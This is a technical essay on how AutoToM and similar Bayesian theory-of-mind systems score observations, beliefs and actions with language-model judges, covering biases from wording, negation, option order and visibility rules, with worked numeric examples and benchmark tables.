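No fixed level of strictness solves this, because whether two names refer to one object depends on the story. The observation prompt contains only the extracted state and the statement, so the sentence that introduced the basket as a hamper may be missing.

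The obvious remedy is to settle on one vocabulary before scoring. AutoToM does this in part by copying the person's actions word for word and by having GPT-4o list the objects and people in the known facts, then use them when it writes hypotheses about an observation. The prompt for belief hypotheses does not require this list. For the ToMi benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also used a version of the stories in which earlier researchers had removed ambiguity about the containers.

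A fuller version would make one extra call per story to list every object with its alternative names, and the program would then use a single name for each object. This would add little to AutoToM's average of about 30 calls per question. But one mistake in the list, such as merging the basket and the hamper, could affect every score. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much their own vocabulary rules improve accuracy.

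Averaging over three paraphrases takes three calls for each judgement instead of one. It works best when the errors are small and some scores are too high while others are too low. If a statement is true and the judge gives two wordings 0.95 and a third 0.05, the average is 0.65, which is more accurate than the third score but less accurate than the other two. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors, because a model that rewrites "basket" as "container" may have made the statement refer to a different object.

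In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for contradictions, including different probabilities for the same event when it was described differently. They expressed each contradiction as a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, a model might give 0.6 to "the keys are in the basket" and 0.4 to "the keys are in the hamper" when both name the same place. Someone using those probabilities as prices could buy a bet that pays one dollar for 60 cents, sell the same bet for 40 cents, and lose 20 cents for certain.

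Filbry and colleagues ran the test both in separate chats and within one chat. AutoToM's judgements correspond to the separate chats, in which the model cannot see its earlier answer and adjust the next one to match. Filbry and colleagues' main finding, which did not concern paraphrase, was that models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating on evidence, and did far better when they could reason and run code.

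### Seeing that something is absent

Suppose Mia is in the garden and the keys are in the basket indoors. The position of "not" decides whether a statement about her is true:

- Mia sees that the keys are not in the drawer.
- Mia does not see that the keys are in the drawer.

The first is false, because she cannot see into the drawer. The second is true, and would be true even if the keys were in the drawer. If she thought the keys were equally likely to be in the drawer or the basket, seeing that the drawer has no keys should make her think they are in the basket, while being unable to see into the drawer should leave her belief unchanged.

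AutoToM's prompt for observation hypotheses requires the first form whenever the known facts contain "not". Zhang and colleagues give no reason, but the requirement is consistent with the rest of the system. When a person perceives nothing new at a step, AutoToM writes no observation and leaves the person's belief unchanged. A statement that Mia "does not see" something would treat this lack of information as an observation, and the model would next have to judge whether her belief is "aligned" with it, even though it contains nothing for her belief to match.

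The rule can go wrong when "not" already applies to the verb "see". If the known facts include "Mia did not see the keys in the drawer", a model that follows the rule literally will write "Mia sees that the keys are not in the drawer". The new sentence implies that the drawer has no keys, when Mia may not have looked there.

The same slip is easy to make with beliefs. In the example where Mark is looking for a salmon, one possible answer is that he thinks it is not in the microwave. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is improbable because Mark would not open the microwave if he "does not believe there is one inside". But if Mark had no idea where the salmon was, he would also not believe there was one inside, and he would have a good reason to look.

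Language models also sometimes answer as if the word "not" were absent. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs of questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The pairs cover facts, logical puzzles and pictures. For each question that a model answered correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated version, where that answer is wrong.

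The eight models repeated their answers in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the fault is not limited to small or old models. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models to find out why. Negation weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote an alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer had strong support, the weakening was sometimes too small to displace it.

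These rates probably overstate the risk for a likelihood judge. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a slip and answer the question without it. The models also had to produce an alternative, whereas a judge only accepts or rejects a finished statement. But if the link with confidence carries over, a judge will be most likely to miss the "not" when the story strongly suggests that the keys are in the drawer, and false beliefs are often ones that the story strongly suggests.

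A program can avoid some negated statements without extra calls. To score "Mia does not see that the keys are in the drawer", it can score the version without "not" and subtract the result from one. Scoring both versions takes one more call but provides a check, because the two scores should sum to one. If the scores were 0.05 and 0.40, the judge would have mishandled one of the versions.

Subtraction does not work for "sees that the keys are not in the drawer", because Mia may not see whether they are there. The program can instead describe what she does see, for example that the drawer holds only socks. Yoon and colleagues reduced negation failures through further training, with larger corrections for more confident answers, but only someone who can retrain the judge can do this.

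### Instructions that put scores on different scales

AutoToM includes the instruction to count anything possible as likely in only three of its eight likelihood prompts. The others come with different guidance.

| What the judge scores | Does "possible" count as likely? | Other guidance in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, given the state | No | The wording must be precise |
| Initial belief | Yes | Assume the person missed a change unless the story clearly says otherwise |
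| Belief, given an observation and the earlier belief | No | A mismatch is very unlikely |
| Belief, given the state and the earlier belief | No | A mismatch is very unlikely |
| Action, given a belief and a goal | Yes | A mismatch is very unlikely, unless the goal is to hinder someone |
| Which of two actions is better | Yes | Consider the possible next actions |
| Action, given also a belief about someone else's goal | No | Separate rules for helping and hindering |
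| Utterance, given a belief and a goal | No | A helpful person's words must strictly reflect the belief |

Only the ratios between scores matter, so an instruction that multiplied every score from its prompt by the same number would do no harm. A lenient instruction shrinks the ratio between high and low scores because it mostly raises the low ones. A score of 0.95 has little room to rise, while 0.10 can become 0.40.

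In logarithms, the product of factors becomes a sum, and the effect is easier to see:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ kᵢ · log(likelihood ratio of factor i)

In exact inference every k is 1. A lenient prompt gives its factor a k below 1, and a prompt that pushes scores towards the extremes gives its factor a k above 1. The wording of the prompts therefore determines how much weight each factor gets in the calculation.

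This can change the answer. Suppose Mia stood where she could have seen the keys go into the basket, which favours the basket belief by 4 to 1. She then opens the drawer, which favours the drawer belief by 9 to 1. The exact odds are 9/4, or 2.25 to 1, for the drawer. If a lenient prompt leads the model to score the action at 0.95 under the drawer belief and 0.40 under the basket belief, the action's ratio falls to about 2.4, which corresponds to a k of 0.39. The odds for the drawer are then 2.4/4, or 0.6 to 1, so the basket belief scores as more likely.

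Adding another person to a story can have the same effect. Once AutoToM includes a belief about someone else's goal, it scores actions with a prompt that lacks the lenient sentence. Mia opening the drawer could then count for more or less than before, even if the other person has nothing to do with her keys.

Using the same sentence in every prompt adds no model calls, but it does not guarantee equal weights, because the sentence may affect a model's scores for actions more than its scores for observations. A more reliable fix is to raise each prompt's scores to a power fitted in advance for that prompt, which adds no calls for later questions. Deleting the lenient sentence could make the scores worse, because that sentence presumably stops GPT-4o from rejecting actions that are merely uncommon.

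### The order and letters of the options

AutoToM always lists "A) Likely" first and "B) Unlikely" second. A judge slightly biased toward the letter A, or toward whichever option comes first, will therefore score every statement too high.

This error does not cancel in the likelihood ratio. Suppose the preference doubles the odds of answering A. A score that should be 0.9 (odds of 9) rises to 0.947 (odds of 18), and a score that should be 0.1 rises to 0.182, so the ratio between them falls from 9 to 5.2. A preference of the same strength for B would raise the ratio to about 15.5.

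Asking again with "A) Unlikely" and "B) Likely" removes the error if the preference has the same strength each time. Write x for the log-odds of "likely" that an unbiased judge would give, and b for the preference for A:

- original order: x + b
- swapped order: x − b
- average of the two: x

For the score of 0.9, the odds are 18 in one order and 4.5 in the other. Their product is 81, and its square root is 9, the correct value. Averaging the scores instead gives 0.883 and 0.117, a ratio of about 7.5, so part of the error remains. Multiplying the two probabilities without taking the square root is fine for choosing a label, but it counts the same evidence twice.

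Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured how often option order matters, using 41 versions of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each one appeared once at every letter. One question was what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small model, chose A in all four orders, so its answers were heat, electrical, solar and light in turn.

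They separated two things that a single bias score mixes together. The flip rate is the share of questions where the chosen option changes with the order. The positional skew is how unevenly the changing answers fall on the letters. If each option appears equally often at each letter, then

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

When each option appears once under each letter, a model that keeps choosing the same option picks each letter once, so its answers cannot make the letter totals uneven. A likelihood judge with two labels gives one A and one B if its verdict is steady, but the same letter twice if it picks the letter regardless of the statement.

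Models flipped between answers most often when their two leading options had similar probabilities. If likelihood judges behave the same way, their least reliable scores are the middling ones, which a hypothesis such as "no idea" should often receive.

Ok and colleagues also compared remedies. One estimates a model's preference for each option letter from 5% of the questions, then divides that preference out of the model's probabilities on the rest. Another combines the probabilities from showing the options in one order and then in reverse. The gains below are averages over questions with at least three options, and the last column shows how much computation each remedy needs for a judge with two labels.

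| Remedy | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the correct answer | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order | Extra calls with two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – | None |
| Divide out the letter preference | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points | About 5% |
| Combine an order with its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points | 100% |
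| Both | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points | 100% |

Dividing out the preference closes the gap between letters nearly as well and takes much less computation, but it hardly changes the flip rate. Combining two orders removed about a third of the flips, and about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping settled on a wrong option. A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may therefore be consistently wrong. Both remedies need token probabilities, which many current models do not provide.

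Newer commercial models seem much less sensitive to order. Ok and colleagues gave three of them 535 multiple-choice questions and asked for a one-letter reply. They compared how often an answer changed after reordering with how often it changed when they repeated the same prompt.

| Model | Answers that changed on repeating | Answers that changed on reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
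| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the options were swapped than when the question was repeated in the same order. The other two models changed their answers about as often in both cases. A cautious statistical test found no preference for particular letters in any of the three.

Older results were far worse. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 91.67% of the time. They removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt. *GYROval* also reports that the bias remained when a model was told that the options were in random order or asked to reason step by step, so reasoning alone may not fix it.

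An average over many questions can also hide the effect. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) placed the correct option in each of four slots for 400 legal questions and showed three models the options without the question. Accuracy averaged over the slots differed from accuracy in the original order by at most 2.2 percentage points. The small difference is reassuring for a benchmark, but errors in opposite directions can cancel across 400 questions and still make the posterior for one story about Mia badly wrong.

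The legal study's reasoning offers a useful check on a likelihood judge. If a judge ignored the statement and chose letters at a fixed rate, its scores for "likely" in the two answer orders would sum to one. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for the same statement are consistent with a judge that chooses the letter A more often regardless of the statement, while 0.8 and 0.75 show that the scores depended mostly on the statement.

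### The order of the evidence

If Mia opens the drawer first on three mornings and the basket first on a fourth, with the same belief each time, the order in which the prompt lists those mornings should not matter. Statisticians call such observations *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering has the same probability. Bayes' rule gives the same result for every ordering because numbers can be multiplied in any order. Language models read text from beginning to end, and nothing guarantees that they will treat the orderings alike.

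Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested exchangeability indirectly on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They showed a model 50 coin flips, had it generate more, and checked whether its average prediction drifted. Under exchangeability it should not, because flips the model made up contain no new information about the coin. Most models passed when they generated 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures became more common with 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version of the test about patients' symptoms and diseases.

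Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accepted that models violate exchangeability and measured how much it costs. They used log loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. For evidence with no natural order, they proved that

average loss of a single order = loss of the averaged prediction + J, with J ≥ 0

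Suppose one order gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. The losses are 0.105 and 0.511, with a mean of 0.308. The averaged prediction is 0.75, with a loss of 0.288, so J, the difference between the two, is 0.020. The loss of the averaged prediction can never be higher than the mean loss from picking an order at random, because the logarithm is concave. The same argument applies to averaging over paraphrases, provided they mean the same thing.

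The measured gains from averaging over example orders were mostly small. On 1,200 general-knowledge questions, Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the same eight worked examples in 16 different orders. The probability of the correct answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points. Averaging the predictions from all 16 orders reduced the loss by 0.0023 and raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The averaged prediction got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order.

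The gain from averaging was larger when the prompt contained passages of evidence, a setup closer to a judge reading facts about a story. On about 3,000 questions with 3 to 60 passages each, averaging reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by 0.104 per token, equivalent to raising the typical probability of each correct token by 11%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was only 1%. Both are small open models, and neither test involved judging how likely something is.

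Shuffling is wrong when the order carries meaning. In one of Chlon and colleagues' tests, the answer depended on the first example in the prompt, and changing the model so that it couldn't tell which example came first raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Order also matters in a person's search, because opening the drawer after finding the basket empty suggests something different from opening it first. A program can safely shuffle a list of what each cupboard contains, but it should keep Mia's actions in order.

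AutoToM's structure already limits the problem. Each prompt for an action contains one action, a belief and a goal, and ordinary code combines the results, so the order of the factors has no effect. The main exception is the prompt for initial beliefs, which includes the story itself.

### Combining the remedies

Using every combination of two label orders, three paraphrases and eight orders of the background facts turns one judgement into 48 calls. If 20 of AutoToM's calls for a question were likelihood judgements, these remedies would turn them into 960.

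A program that already samples each judgement several times can vary the prompt between samples without making extra calls. With twelve samples, it can use each label order six times, spread three paraphrases evenly across the prompts and shuffle the background facts each time. The share of "likely" answers is then an average over wordings as well as over the model's randomness. Twelve samples are too few to measure each effect precisely, but if the model picks "likely" five times out of six when it is option A and once out of six when it is option B, there is good reason to distrust the score.

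## Judging what an agent can observe from its location

Clear wording does not help if the judge is wrong about what a person could see. P(o | s), the probability of an observation given the true state, represents this judgment. Errors in it also affect judgments about beliefs and actions, because the observation shapes the belief and the belief shapes the action.

Suppose Mia put her keys in the drawer and left the hall. While she was away, Tom moved them to a basket, closed its lid and went out. Mia has now come back. AutoToM handles her return in four steps:

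1. GPT-4o writes out the state, for example "The keys are in the basket. The basket is in the hall. Mia is in the hall."
2. GPT-4o takes Mia's perspective and proposes candidate observations, such as "Mia sees that the keys are in the basket."
3. The likelihood judge reads the state and one candidate, and answers "likely" or "unlikely".
4. The program drops candidates with very low scores and passes the rest to another prompt, which asks about Mia's new belief.

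The prompt in step 3 includes the rule that a person probably observes every object and event at her own location, and probably nothing elsewhere. If the state does not mention her, she observes nothing. The judge must also rely on the state alone and not imagine further details.

The rule that people can observe everything in the room they are in suits ToMi, a benchmark about objects that someone moves. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that ToMi's stories make this assumption. In one story, Ella and Lucas both count as perceiving that some boots are in a cupboard, although nobody opens it.

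The rule suits household searches less well, because a closed cabinet hides its contents. But AutoToM answers 96.67% of the belief questions in MMToM-QA correctly, so the rule cannot be causing many errors there. Sometimes the last action alone is enough to determine the answer, as it was when Mark was about to open the microwave.

### Where location is a poor guide

A visibility rule written in code makes a useful comparison. Yi and colleagues built one into PDDL-Mind, a system named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, which defines each action by its preconditions and effects. A language model translates the story into actions in this language, and a program carries them out.

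In PDDL-Mind's published rules, a person who enters a room sees the objects in it. Opening a container reveals its contents. A person hears an utterance only if she is in the same place as the speaker. The table shows how these rules, and the rule in AutoToM's prompt, apply to six situations.

| Situation | PDDL-Mind's rules | AutoToM's prompt | What Mia would perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in a closed drawer in her room | Not seen until she opens it | Probably seen | Only the outside of the drawer |
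| Keys in the next room, with the door open | Not seen until she goes in | Probably not seen | Depends on her line of sight |
| Keys in a closed transparent box in her room | Not seen until she opens it | Probably seen | The keys |
| Tom phones from work to say where the keys are | Heard if the call counts as a shared place | Probably not heard | Tom's words |
| She returns after Tom moved the keys to a closed basket | Not seen, but earlier sightings stay on record | New place probably seen | Only the outside of the basket |
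| The text omits where she is | The program ignores her actions | Nothing observed | Depends on the rest of the story |

The AutoToM column gives the answers that follow from AutoToM's instructions. GPT-4o may use common sense and depart from those instructions, so its actual answers could be better or worse.

Neither set of rules distinguishes a closed drawer from a transparent box, so each gets one of the two wrong. PDDL-Mind could fix this with one extra property for transparent containers. AutoToM's prompt could include a sentence about closed containers, but this would help only when the state text says which containers are closed.

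Both also treat a room as sealed, so they fail when a door is open. The exact models of small worlds avoid this by calculating lines of sight, but few written stories give the positions needed to do that.

Sound is hard to assign to a location. PDDL-Mind can create an abstract place called "conversation" and put every speaker there, which would cover a phone call if the language model codes it that way. In FANToM, a benchmark in which people join and leave conversations, a newcomer might remark that the conversation sounds interesting, having clearly overheard some of it. Jung and colleagues counted such a person as a listener only from her first words, because nobody could tell when she had started listening.

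AutoToM risks missing a person's location because its prompt for extracting the state accepts "A is in B" but excludes "A entered B", which describes an action. Stories often place people by describing their movements. When a story doesn't state the current situation, GPT-4o has to infer it from the previous state and the latest action. If the inferred state omits Mia's location, the judge should reject every candidate observation, including the true one.

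Code can fail in a similar way. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, a man walks to a kitchen cabinet and opens it. GPT-4o wrongly classified the cabinet as a location, so the program rejected his next action and never recorded what he saw inside.

People in the same room also don't perceive each other's thoughts. Jung and colleagues drafted their annotations with SymbolicToM, a program that tracks beliefs as graphs. For the sentence "Olivia loves the skirt", the program listed everyone in the room as a perceiver, and the researchers had to cut the list to Olivia alone.

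### The transparent bag and the glass chest

In early 2023, GPT-3.5 misjudged some of these situations. Michal Kosinski had reported that the model passed classic false-belief stories. Ullman changed details that should have reversed the answers and measured the probability of each completion (*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, 2023).

In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly assigned a 99% probability to Sam believing the bag held chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly assigned a 98% probability to John thinking the cat was still in the basket.

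| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| The basket becomes a glass chest and the box is transparent | John thinks the cat is in the chest | 94% |
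| The cat sits on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |

The error with the glass chest persisted even when the story said John looked carefully around the room. The form of the question also affected the answer. When the transparent-bag story went on to say that Sam is delighted because she loves eating what she has found, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Adding a space to the prompt reversed that result.

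Researchers disagree about whether such errors concern beliefs. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) argue that a model which misses the significance of a transparent box has misunderstood what the person sees, but may still reason correctly from what the person sees to what they believe. Adding a sentence saying that the person could see through the object reduced these errors in GPT-4. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story one step at a time and reached a similar conclusion, finding that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it.

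On this account, the mistake is in P(o | s), not in the belief update. Systems such as AutoToM would then have an advantage, because they score the two separately and could correct P(o | s) without changing the belief update.

### From a wrong observation to a wrong belief

Mia's return shows how much damage one wrong observation can do. Take two candidates:

- Mia sees that the keys are in the basket.
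- Mia sees a closed drawer and a closed basket.

She last believed that the keys were in the drawer. If she sees them in the basket, suppose the belief prompt gives the basket 0.95 and the drawer 0.05. If she sees only closed containers, her old belief should survive, so the scores are the other way round. The weight of each belief is

Σ P(b | b′, o) · P(o | s), summed over the two observations

If visibility is judged correctly, the probability of seeing the keys is about 0.02 and the probability of seeing closed containers is 0.98. The drawer belief then has a probability of 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.93.

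A judge that follows the location rule might instead give 0.90 to Mia seeing the keys and only 0.10 to the other candidate, because the state text never describes the containers as closed and the judge must not imagine details. The drawer belief falls to 0.14. The last column of the table adds the evidence that Mia then opens the drawer first, using the earlier likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1.

| How the observations score | Sees the keys | Sees closed containers | Drawer belief on her return | Drawer belief after she opens the drawer |
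|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct visibility | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Judge accepts both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Judge accepts only the keys | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| The same, but the program drops the low score | 0.90 | – | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The action can correct the answer as long as both observations remain in the calculation. In the last row, the program has dropped the observation that best explains why Mia went to the drawer, so the basket belief scores highest.

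In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a chef called Kofi adds peanut butter to a soup, an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi continues cooking. The story doesn't say that Kofi noticed, but AutoToM recorded him as observing the tomato paste and concluded that he believed it was in the soup. The location rule makes this error more likely, since Kofi is presumably standing at the pot.

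A user then told AutoToM that nobody knew whether Kofi had seen the paste, and that his goal should mention peanut butter. AutoToM changed its answer to peanut butter. Because the user made both corrections at once, the example can't show whether the first alone would have changed the answer.

### How the true state leaks into a belief

The next factor, P(b | b′, o), is the probability of a new belief b given the previous belief b′ and an observation o. AutoToM's prompt gives the judge the previous belief, the observation and a candidate for the new belief, along with the rule that a belief inconsistent with the observation is very unlikely.

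An exact model treats a belief as a set of probabilities and updates each one:

b(s) ∝ P(o | s) · b′(s)

Here b(s) and b′(s) are the probabilities that the person gives to state s before and after the observation. Suppose Mia is 80% sure that her keys are in the drawer and 20% sure that they are in the basket. She glances into the messy drawer and doesn't see them, but a glance would miss them 30% of the time if they were there. The drawer's weight is now 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the basket's is still 0.2, so the drawer remains slightly more probable, at 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55.

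AutoToM's prompt does not separately account for how reliable a glance is, so a judge that reads "Mia sees no keys in the drawer" may well reject the belief that they are there. The prompt also gives no guidance for an observation that doesn't mention the keys, so the judge has to assume, without being told, that old beliefs persist.

The prompt does, however, withhold the true state, which is what the model requires. Once the observation and the earlier belief are known, the state should make no further difference:

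P(b | b′, o, s) = P(b | b′, o)

A judge given the keys' true location can break this rule by treating that location as where Mia believes they are.

The most direct leak is in a different prompt, which AutoToM uses when its model has no observation variable. The prompt gives the judge the true state and the previous belief, with an instruction to treat a belief inconsistent with the state as very unlikely. The judge would then favour the basket even if Mia had never come home. The instruction is reasonable for an agent who can see everything, but it makes the judge rate any false belief as almost impossible.

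AutoToM can replace this prompt by adding the observation variable, but only while its answer is too uncertain. If the leak gives the basket belief a probability of 0.95, the entropy and penalty add up to about 0.22. This is well below the stopping threshold of 0.693, so AutoToM would accept the wrong answer.

The prompt for initial beliefs also shows the judge what is true, because it contains the whole story. It has the judge assume by default that a person missed a change, which helps keep the judge from crediting the person with knowledge from the rest of the story. The observation prompt has the opposite default. If Tom moves the keys while Mia is reading in the same room, a judge given the observation prompt would probably conclude that she saw him, while a judge given the initial-belief prompt would probably conclude that she did not.

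### Knowing who saw what is not enough

Jung and colleagues tested the step from perception to belief separately. They took 600 pairs of stories and questions from ToMi, half about true beliefs and half about false ones, and listed which characters perceived what each sentence described. They also annotated conversations from FANToM.

Eight models first had to produce these lists themselves. On average, they correctly identified the perceivers for 78.1% of the ToMi sentences and 92.6% of the FANToM utterances. The prompt for ToMi supplied almost the same location rule as AutoToM's, and ToMi's stories follow that rule, so the ToMi score does not show whether a model could work out for itself that a drawer hides its contents.

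The researchers then gave the models the correct lists and asked about beliefs. In another test, a program used the lists to delete every sentence about something the person had not perceived. The table shows the results for ToMi's false-belief stories.

| Model | Perceivers identified | Beliefs, original story | Beliefs, with the correct lists | Beliefs, with unseen sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
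| GPT-4 Turbo | 95.0% | 78.0% | 72.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88.6% | 27.7% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 32.0% | 98.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.7% | 59.7% | 60.7% | 97.0% |

Telling the models which events each person had seen helped little and sometimes hurt, but when the sentences about unseen events were deleted, all five models scored at least 97%. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble ignoring information that the person lacked. This is good evidence that leakage occurs and that AutoToM is right to keep the state out of its main belief prompt.

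Deletion lowers accuracy when the person's belief is true. On those stories, GPT-4o scored 85.4% with the lists and 66.0% after deletion. Deletion also depends on correct lists. When GPT-4o made its own lists, it scored 91.5% on false-belief stories, barely above its 90.4% with the original story.

### What AutoToM gains and loses on each type of question

BigToM, the source of Kavya's story, separates some of these steps. Gandhi and colleagues designed a template with slots for what a person wants, sees, believes and does, and GPT-4 filled it in to create 200 scenarios. Each scenario has 25 versions, for a total of 5,000 test items.

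In one scenario, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. The forward questions include whether Noor saw the swap, so they test the belief update but not P(o | s). The backward questions omit this, so the model has to infer both what she saw and what she believes.

| Benchmark and question | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o | Change in points |
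|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, a person's belief | 80.25% | 95.00% | +14.75 |
| ToMi, a belief about another's belief | 62.25% | 77.50% | +15.25 |
| ToMi, where the object is now | 100.00% | 93.00% | −7.00 |
| ToMi, where the object was at first | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 |
| BigToM forward, true belief | 96.00% | 91.25% | −4.75 |
| BigToM forward, false belief | 88.50% | 93.75% | +5.25 |
| BigToM backward, true belief | 63.50% | 73.00% | +9.50 |
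| BigToM backward, false belief | 62.00% | 78.50% | +16.50 |

AutoToM does worse than GPT-4o on questions about where an object is now, even though they don't require inferring anyone's mental state. GPT-4o can read the answer in the story, but AutoToM first has to turn the story into states and actions. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the errors. If AutoToM extracted the wrong state, its judgments about what agents could observe in that state may also be wrong.

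These plain questions count for only a tenth of the total ToMi score, so the loss on them lowers AutoToM's overall score by 0.7 points. The two kinds of belief question together raise it by 12 points.

On BigToM's forward questions, AutoToM improved on false beliefs by about as much as it got worse on true ones. A system that too often assumes people miss changes would produce this pattern, but other faults could too, and Zhang and colleagues do not report errors for each prompt.

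The backward questions are hard partly because the stories don't make clear whether the person observed the change. People answered only 82% of the true-belief questions and 72% of the false-belief questions correctly, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to real uncertainty about whether the person had learned of the change. A careful calculation should sometimes return a middling probability, as AutoToM's first model did for Kavya, but the benchmark accepts only one answer.

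Gandhi and colleagues also found that mentioning an earlier belief can bias a model towards answering with it. When the story stated the person's initial belief, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 62% on backward true-belief questions and rose from 53% to 77% on the false-belief ones, where the old belief is the right answer. AutoToM's prompt for updating beliefs always states the previous belief, so its judge may have the same bias.

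### State tracking and perspective in newer tests

Newer models rarely fail BigToM's forward belief questions, but they still have trouble keeping track of a long series of events. Yi and colleagues used PDDL-Mind to measure the effect of this difficulty. When GPT-4o translated each story into formal actions and answered from those, it scored 77.4% on MMToM-QA and 79.6% on MuMA-ToM. The scores rose to 88.3% and 88.8% when the program also executed the actions and listed what each person had seen and heard, which it did without extra model calls.

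Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved with PDDL-Mind, from 69.4% and 58.6% when it reasoned step by step from the original stories to 90.9% and 88.6%. People scored 82.5% and 93.5%. Yi and colleagues then examined 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong. The program's record of events was wrong or incomplete in 13 of them, and in the other 27 GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record.

A correct answer to a false-belief story does not prove that a model worked out what the person could see. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that a group of attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) in the open model Qwen2.5-14B track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared in stories about outdated photographs, which involve nobody's point of view.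 The researchers leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs.

The standard benchmarks provide little evidence about whether models can judge what an agent can observe from its location. *CogToM* (2026) compares the abilities that different benchmarks cover, including three related to perception. It lists ToMi as covering none of the three, and BigToM as covering only the link between what people see and what they do, not working out what someone sees from a different position.

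*SpatialToM* (2026) tests this judgment directly with 1,172 questions about three-dimensional scenes, using images and 812 video clips. The model is given the view of one agent exploring the scene and has to judge what another agent can see, knows or will do. The two agents can have different views and may have explored different places. A rule that gives everyone at a location the same observations cannot represent these differences.

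## Judging whether an action fits a belief and a goal

P(a | b, g), the probability of an action given a belief and a goal, is the only likelihood in the formula that depends on the goal. So if the action scores are wrong, the rest of the calculation cannot reveal what a person wants. BIP-ALM, LIMP and AutoToM each obtain this probability differently, though Chuanyang Jin and Tianmin Shu worked on all three systems.

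### BIP-ALM: the probability of the next action

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, built BIP-ALM around a small language model, either GPT-J or LLaMA 2. It compares two hypotheses, each made of a goal and a belief, in four steps:

1. GPT-4 and a vision module turn text and video into symbols, such as In(apple, fridge) for a fact and "walk towards kitchen" for an action.
2. The program estimates what the person could see at each step and updates a list of places where she might think the object is.
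3. It gives the small model the goal, the state and that list, followed by the word "action:", and records the probability of what the person actually did next.
4. It multiplies these probabilities over the whole story under each hypothesis and takes the ratio.

Because the model spreads its probability over possible continuations, opening the microwave competes with everything else the person might have done.

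The list of places makes negative beliefs easy to write. Suppose Mia's keys could be in the drawer, in the basket or on the shelf. For "Mia thinks the keys are not in the drawer", the program deletes the drawer from the list. For the opposite belief, it keeps the drawer and deletes one of the other places. If opening the drawer is least probable when the drawer is missing from the list, the program infers that Mia thinks the keys could be there. The list doesn't show how likely she thinks each place is, so the prompt is the same whether she is 95% sure the keys are in the drawer or gives it a 5% chance.

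In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, Elizabeth wants a water glass and is about to open a microwave that contains only cupcakes and a plate. BIP-ALM's likelihood ratio for this action is 1.82 in favour of her believing that a glass is inside. With even priors, this gives that belief a probability of about 65%, which is enough for BIP-ALM to choose the right answer.

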